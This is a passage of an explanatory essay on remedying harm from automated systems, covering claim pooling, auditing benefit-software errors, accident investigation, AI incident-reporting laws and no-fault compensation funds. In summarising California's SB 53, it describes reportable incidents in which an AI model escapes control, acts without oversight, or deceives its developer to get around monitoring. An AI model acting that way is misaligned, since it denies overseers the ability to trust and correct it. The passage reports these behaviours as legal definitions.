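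Whether any of this could withstand a legal challenge depends on what worried the justices. Salib reads their decisions as demanding accuracy about each person, which a good enough model could provide. Abramowicz reads them as requiring more than accuracy. A right to challenge the estimate might help, because it would let both sides present evidence about the individual, but he doubts that the justices want a way around their own rule.

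### Pooling the claims first

His own proposal avoids the rule by having the claimants sue as a single plaintiff. Before going to court, they pool their claims through a partnership, a trust, or a signed agreement to share the proceeds, and they settle how to divide the money. Because trial time is limited, the pool presents evidence about a random sample of its claims. The court makes one award to the pool, so it never enters a judgment for a person whose evidence it has not heard.

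Suppose 99 members lost $100,000 each and one woman lost $1 million, for a total of $10.9 million. They agree to give her a share proportional to her loss, about 9.2 percent. The court hears ten cases chosen at random, and we assume for simplicity that it values each one correctly.

| | Court's award to the pool | Her share | Each other member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her case is not in the sample (90% chance) | $10 million | $917,000 | $92,000 |
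| Her case is in the sample (10% chance) | $19 million | $1.74 million | $174,000 |

If a court gave everyone the sample average, as in *Cimino*, she would have a 90 percent chance of getting $100,000. In the pool, she gets at least $917,000. The sample determines the company's total payment, which the members divide according to the agreement. The company takes more risk, because it has a one-in-ten chance of overpaying by $8.1 million.

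Pooling also compares well with a 2005 proposal by David Rosenberg and the economist Steven Shavell, which resembles Rosenberg's later plan to pick claims at random and multiply the damages. Under the 2005 proposal, a coin toss would end half of all lawsuits with no payment and damages would double in the rest, so a badly injured person would have a 50 percent chance of getting nothing. Abramowicz observes that people who had pooled their claims would share the money even if the coin toss ended some of their lawsuits.

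His plan has practical difficulties. According to a source he cites, every American state bans the sale of personal injury claims, so he relies on sharing agreements and partnerships instead. He sees no clear legal obstacle to those, but a company would surely argue that putting a claim into a partnership amounts to selling it. People with similar injuries also have to find one another, which is easier for families who already share lawyers than for strangers who each lost a few hundred dollars.

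The hardest part is agreeing on the shares. If shares were equal, people with strong claims would do better to stay out, and the pool would fill with weak claims. Abramowicz expects people with stronger claims to bargain for more, as they do in settlements. That works for a woman who already knows she has lost $1 million and has a lawyer who can prove it to the others. But if her illness gets much worse only after she signs, she may be stuck with the share of someone who lost $100,000.

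## How can sampling and individual investigation be combined?

When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, they may assume the refusal was correct and not realize they have a claim they could pool with others. The agency may not know about the error either. An audit can find such errors. A sensible audit uses a random sample to measure how common they are, and individually reviews every case where a mistake would do the most damage.

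### An audit of one million decisions

Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions in a year and flags 1,000 of them as severe, meaning that a mistake could cost someone a home or medical care. Reviewers examine all 1,000 and find 300 errors. They also examine a random 2,000 of the other 999,000 decisions and find 40 errors, a rate of 2 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent range gives

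2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000) = 2% ± 0.6%

Between about 1.4 and 2.6 percent of the unflagged decisions are wrong, affecting roughly 14,000 to 26,000 people. The best estimate is about 20,000.

The auditors have to analyze the two groups separately. Adding them together would give 340 errors in 3,000 reviews, or 11 percent, which is too high because the auditors deliberately looked hardest where mistakes were likely. The correct total is 300 + 0.02 × 999,000, or about 20,300 errors in a million decisions, which is about 2 percent.

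With 3,000 reviews instead of a million, the audit has estimated the size of the problem. But outside the flagged group, it has identified only 40 of the 20,000 people affected. Reviewing 8,000 decisions would halve the margin of error but still identify only about 160 people, because it takes about 50 reviews to find each error.

### Reaching the people nobody sampled

The 40 files are most useful for finding the causes of errors. Suppose 30 of the errors occurred because the software misread the dates of part-time jobs. That fault alone has probably affected about 15,000 people. Programmers can correct it, rerun all the old cases and see which decisions change.

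The agency should first test the new version on the 2,000 files that people have already checked. Suppose it corrects all 30 errors but also changes 20 decisions that were right. At those rates, it would flag about 15,000 real errors and 10,000 correct decisions across the whole year. Reviewers would have 25,000 files to read, which is a lot, but far fewer than a million. The agency should not cut anyone's benefits based on the rerun alone.

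A rerun can't correct an error caused by a missing fact. No new version of Robodebt's software could have found payslips that the government had never requested. If the other ten errors in the sample are of this kind, they represent about 5,000 people, and the agency has to ask for their help. It could write to everyone, explain what went wrong, and offer a review that needs only a short form and no lawyer. If 30 percent of the people with a good claim and 5 percent of everyone else replied, the agency would get about 1,500 good claims and 49,000 bad ones.

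| Step | Files reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged decisions | 1,000 | 300 |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 40 |
| Rerun, then review of changed decisions | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Letters and claims | 50,500 | 1,500 |

The last step is by far the least efficient. At $50 a review, it costs about $2.5 million, or nearly $1,700 for each error found. It would be cheaper if the reviewers noticed that most of the ten people had two employers, because the letters could then go only to people with two employers.

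About 3,500 people would still get nothing. Some will have moved, and others won't understand the letter or will be afraid to reply to it. If each of them lost $1,000, the agency would keep $3.5 million that it owes. A court or legislature could make it pay that estimate, which individual review alone couldn't supply, into a fund, so that the agency wouldn't save money by failing to find people. Paying everyone the average loss would be much worse. If 20,000 people lost $1,000 each and the agency spread the $20 million over everyone who received a decision, each victim would get $20.

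### How severity flags fail

A severity flag can miss serious harm because it relies on the data available to the software. A cut of $200 a month looks minor in a benefits file, but it may get someone evicted. The flag can also repeat the error it is supposed to catch. If the software misreads a man's record and classifies him as not disabled, a flag based on the same record will mark his case as routine. And an agency that finds the reviews expensive can raise the threshold so that fewer cases are flagged.

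With chatbots, there may be no single output to flag. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that harms such as dependence on an AI companion build up over months, so checks on the content of individual replies can't detect them. It adds that the main harms to working-age adults come from trusting a wrong answer and having the authority to act on it. For example, a wrong figure may look harmless in a chatbot's reply but cause harm when an accountant uses it to move money.

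The random sample can be used to estimate how many severe errors the flags miss. Suppose the reviewers also grade the harm done by the 40 errors and find that four were severe. That suggests about 2,000 severe errors outside the flagged group, with a 95 percent range of roughly 500 to 5,100. The flags would then have caught 300 out of about 2,300 severe errors, or 13 percent. Even if none of the 40 had been severe, by the rule of three, there could still be as many as 1,500 severe errors that the flags had missed. An auditor can get a better estimate by taking extra samples from the groups that a mistake would harm most, such as people who have recently been homeless.

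### Investigating a single event

Aviation has long learned from single failures. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gathers recordings, wreckage and testimony, then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to lend technical experts, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The NTSB can't order anyone to make changes, but regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration can.

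In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar planes the next day, and airlines soon found loose bolts on some of them. A month later, the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the panel appeared to have been missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. In 2025, it traced this to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The accident barely changed the rate of deaths or injuries in air travel, but it was a good reason to check similar planes without waiting for that rate to change.

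People may speak more freely to an investigator who isn't trying to blame them. Congress has barred the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can generally use the factual findings of NTSB staff. As a result, a family suing an airline must prove the cause again with its own experts. But the family still gets an explanation, and a 1996 law requires the NTSB, as far as it can, to brief relatives before it briefs the public.

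The same method works for software if someone has kept the version, the inputs and the logs. It can also find causes outside the software, such as the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent inquiry into an incident involving AI agents.

An NTSB inquiry often takes more than a year, so nobody could investigate 20,000 benefit errors that thoroughly. An agency could instead investigate every death and a small random selection of lesser failures. Without the random selection, investigators would learn mostly about the failures that reached the news. Once investigators have found a cause, they can search the records or draw a larger sample to find out how many other people it has affected.

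### Which failures must companies report?

An investigator has to hear about a failure before investigating it. California and New York now have laws on reporting incidents that involve the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has one for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026, but see below |
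| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority or the EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
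| Duty to tell the victim | None | None | None |

The two American laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the California law, lists four kinds. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Two other kinds cover the death or injury of even one person, if it results from a loss of control of the model or from someone stealing or tampering with its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The last kind, which doesn't require any injury, is a model deceiving its developer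 to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Most failures that hurt individuals fall outside this list. A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify. His parents' lawyers could argue that the developer had lost control of the model, but neither law defines "loss of control", and the phrase more naturally describes a model that its developer can't stop. A wrongly refused benefit would not qualify either. The laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and California merely encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

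Victims learn very little even about incidents that qualify for reporting, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. State lawmakers and the governor may see them, though anything the company calls a trade secret might be blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). The public will get an anonymized yearly summary that combines the incidents. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Most people will therefore see only aggregate information, even though the law was meant to bring individual failures to light.

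New York's reports are exempt from disclosure too, and its yearly summaries start in 2028. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The law gives victims no right to sue over a violation, but it doesn't affect their rights under other laws. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office may write rules requiring companies to report or publish more information after an incident.

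One reason to keep reports secret is that a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help the next person. Another is that developers may report more candidly if rivals can't read the reports. But neither reason justifies keeping an injured person from learning even that the company has filed a report about her. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also points out that it is unclear what will happen after a report arrives.

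The European law sets a much lower threshold. Its definition of a "serious incident", as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. It also covers serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI system can cause the harm directly or indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment.

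The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider that has reported an incident to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. Air accident investigators similarly preserve wreckage, but under Article 73 the company does the investigating.

According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining parts of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, unless lawmakers had postponed them. Lawmakers left the date for Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A company could therefore argue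 that it has no high-risk systems yet and nothing to report.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on reporting by August 2025. It published a draft that September, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. The draft would narrow the duty to report, because a breach of fundamental rights would count only if it was significant and on a large scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025). In the benefits example, the agency's software supplier might have to report the 20,000 errors once the audit had revealed them, but a woman's refusal might never be reported if it was the only one of its kind.

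Article 73 mostly does not cover driverless cars, which come under separate vehicle rules, or general chatbots, which are usually not high-risk systems. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so a regulator could still learn of a death linked to a chatbot.

In *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*, the Commission names accountability as one of the aims of incident reporting. Reporting may achieve this by Bovens's definition, since a regulator can question the company and impose consequences, but the injured person has no part in that exchange. Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone ask for an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects her, but she has to know that a system was involved. She may get more help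 from a consumer organisation, because such organisations can now bring collective lawsuits under the Act.

Low reporting thresholds also create work, because minor incidents have to be filtered out. IIHS had to remove hundreds of minor driverless-car crashes before making its comparison. High thresholds leave outsiders to rely on whatever becomes public. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and call such figures severe underestimates. They are probably right, but the increase doesn't show that AI became less safe, because nobody knows how much more people used it. A robotaxi company's crash count is hard to interpret for the same reason if the company doesn't report its miles.

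### Paying victims without proving fault

There is an established way to compensate the few people hurt by a useful product without making each of them sue. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax of 75 cents a dose, or more for vaccines that protect against several diseases, pays for the program. Since 2006, it has compensated about one person for every million doses, according to government figures. If the average award were $400,000, awards would cost 40 cents a dose.

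To qualify, a person must have received a vaccine the programme covers, and the injury must have lasted more than six months, required a hospital stay with surgery, or caused death. The claimant generally has three years from the first symptom to file a claim against the government. A special master decides the claim without a jury, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

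Causation is difficult to prove, so the programme uses a table of injuries and when they must begin. If Guillain-Barré syndrome begins between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu shot, for example, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Someone whose injury is not in the table can still win, but has to prove causation with her own evidence. The programme therefore relies mostly on population research to determine cause, and on evidence about the individual to determine how much she receives. In *Cimino*, by contrast, the court assumed that the workers had been exposed and averaged their losses.

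The programme doesn't cap payments for medical care and lost earnings, so they can reflect each person's losses rather than an average. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and had not raised them by 2025, although prices had roughly tripled. The programme also covers reasonable legal fees, even for people who lose, if their claim had a reasonable basis.

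The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has been much slower than Congress intended. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a claim, not counting suspensions. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. One reason was that more than 5,000 families claimed vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters heard six test cases and rejected all of them in 2009 and 2010. Those decisions didn't bind the other families, but most of their claims ended in dismissal.

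No-fault programmes can still pay victims little. People who said that COVID-19 vaccines had injured them had to apply to a different federal programme, which gave them only a year to file and paid nothing for pain or legal fees. By mid-2025, it had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims.

Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, proposed a similar system for cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, their manufacturers would pay into a fund that would compensate anyone physically injured in the operation of such a vehicle, in place of a lawsuit. Abraham and Rabin thought courts would struggle to decide whether software that had learned to drive from examples was "defective". Compensation from the fund would not depend on that decision, or on Geistfeld's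 question of whether a system was "fully functioning" when it crashed.

Under their plan, the child whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica could receive compensation without anyone deciding whether 17 miles per hour was too fast outside a school. That would be quicker and cheaper for her family. But the question about speed, which matters most for the safety of other children, would stay open unless the NTSB or another investigator answered it.

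The main drawback of a fund like this is that it makes no finding of fault, and often it gives no explanation either. Around 60 percent of the vaccine programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so many recipients get no official answer about the cause.

How much deterrence is lost depends on how a fund charges companies. Suppose two car makers' vehicles drive the same number of miles and each injury costs $100,000. One maker causes 10 injuries a year and the other 40, for a total of $5 million. If the fund charges by the mile, each pays $2.5 million. If the more dangerous maker then halves its injuries, the total falls by $2 million, but that maker saves only $1 million and its competitor gets the rest. If the fund instead charges each maker for the injuries it causes, the more dangerous one pays $4 million and would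 keep the full $2 million saving. A fund for automated vehicles could easily charge this way, since it is usually clear who made the car.

The vaccine tax is the same whether a company's product injures many people or few. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court also held that the 1986 law prevents people from suing manufacturers for failing to design a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their designs. Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that federal agencies had that job.

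No-fault compensation would be harder to apply to chatbots than to cars or vaccines, because the fund must still decide whether the product caused the injury. That is usually simple after a car crash, and manageable when a reaction listed in an injury table follows a vaccine within days. Nobody has a comparable table for deciding whether a chatbot caused a delusion, and a fund that paid every user who had a mental-health crisis would mostly pay for crises the chatbot did not cause.

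Regulators can correct a dangerous product without waiting for lawsuits if someone collects reports and acts on them. In August 1998 the US approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following July, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. These reports could not establish a rate, but health officials recommended suspending the vaccine while researchers compared babies who had the obstruction with babies who did not. They found the risk was about 20 times as high in the two weeks or so after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October.
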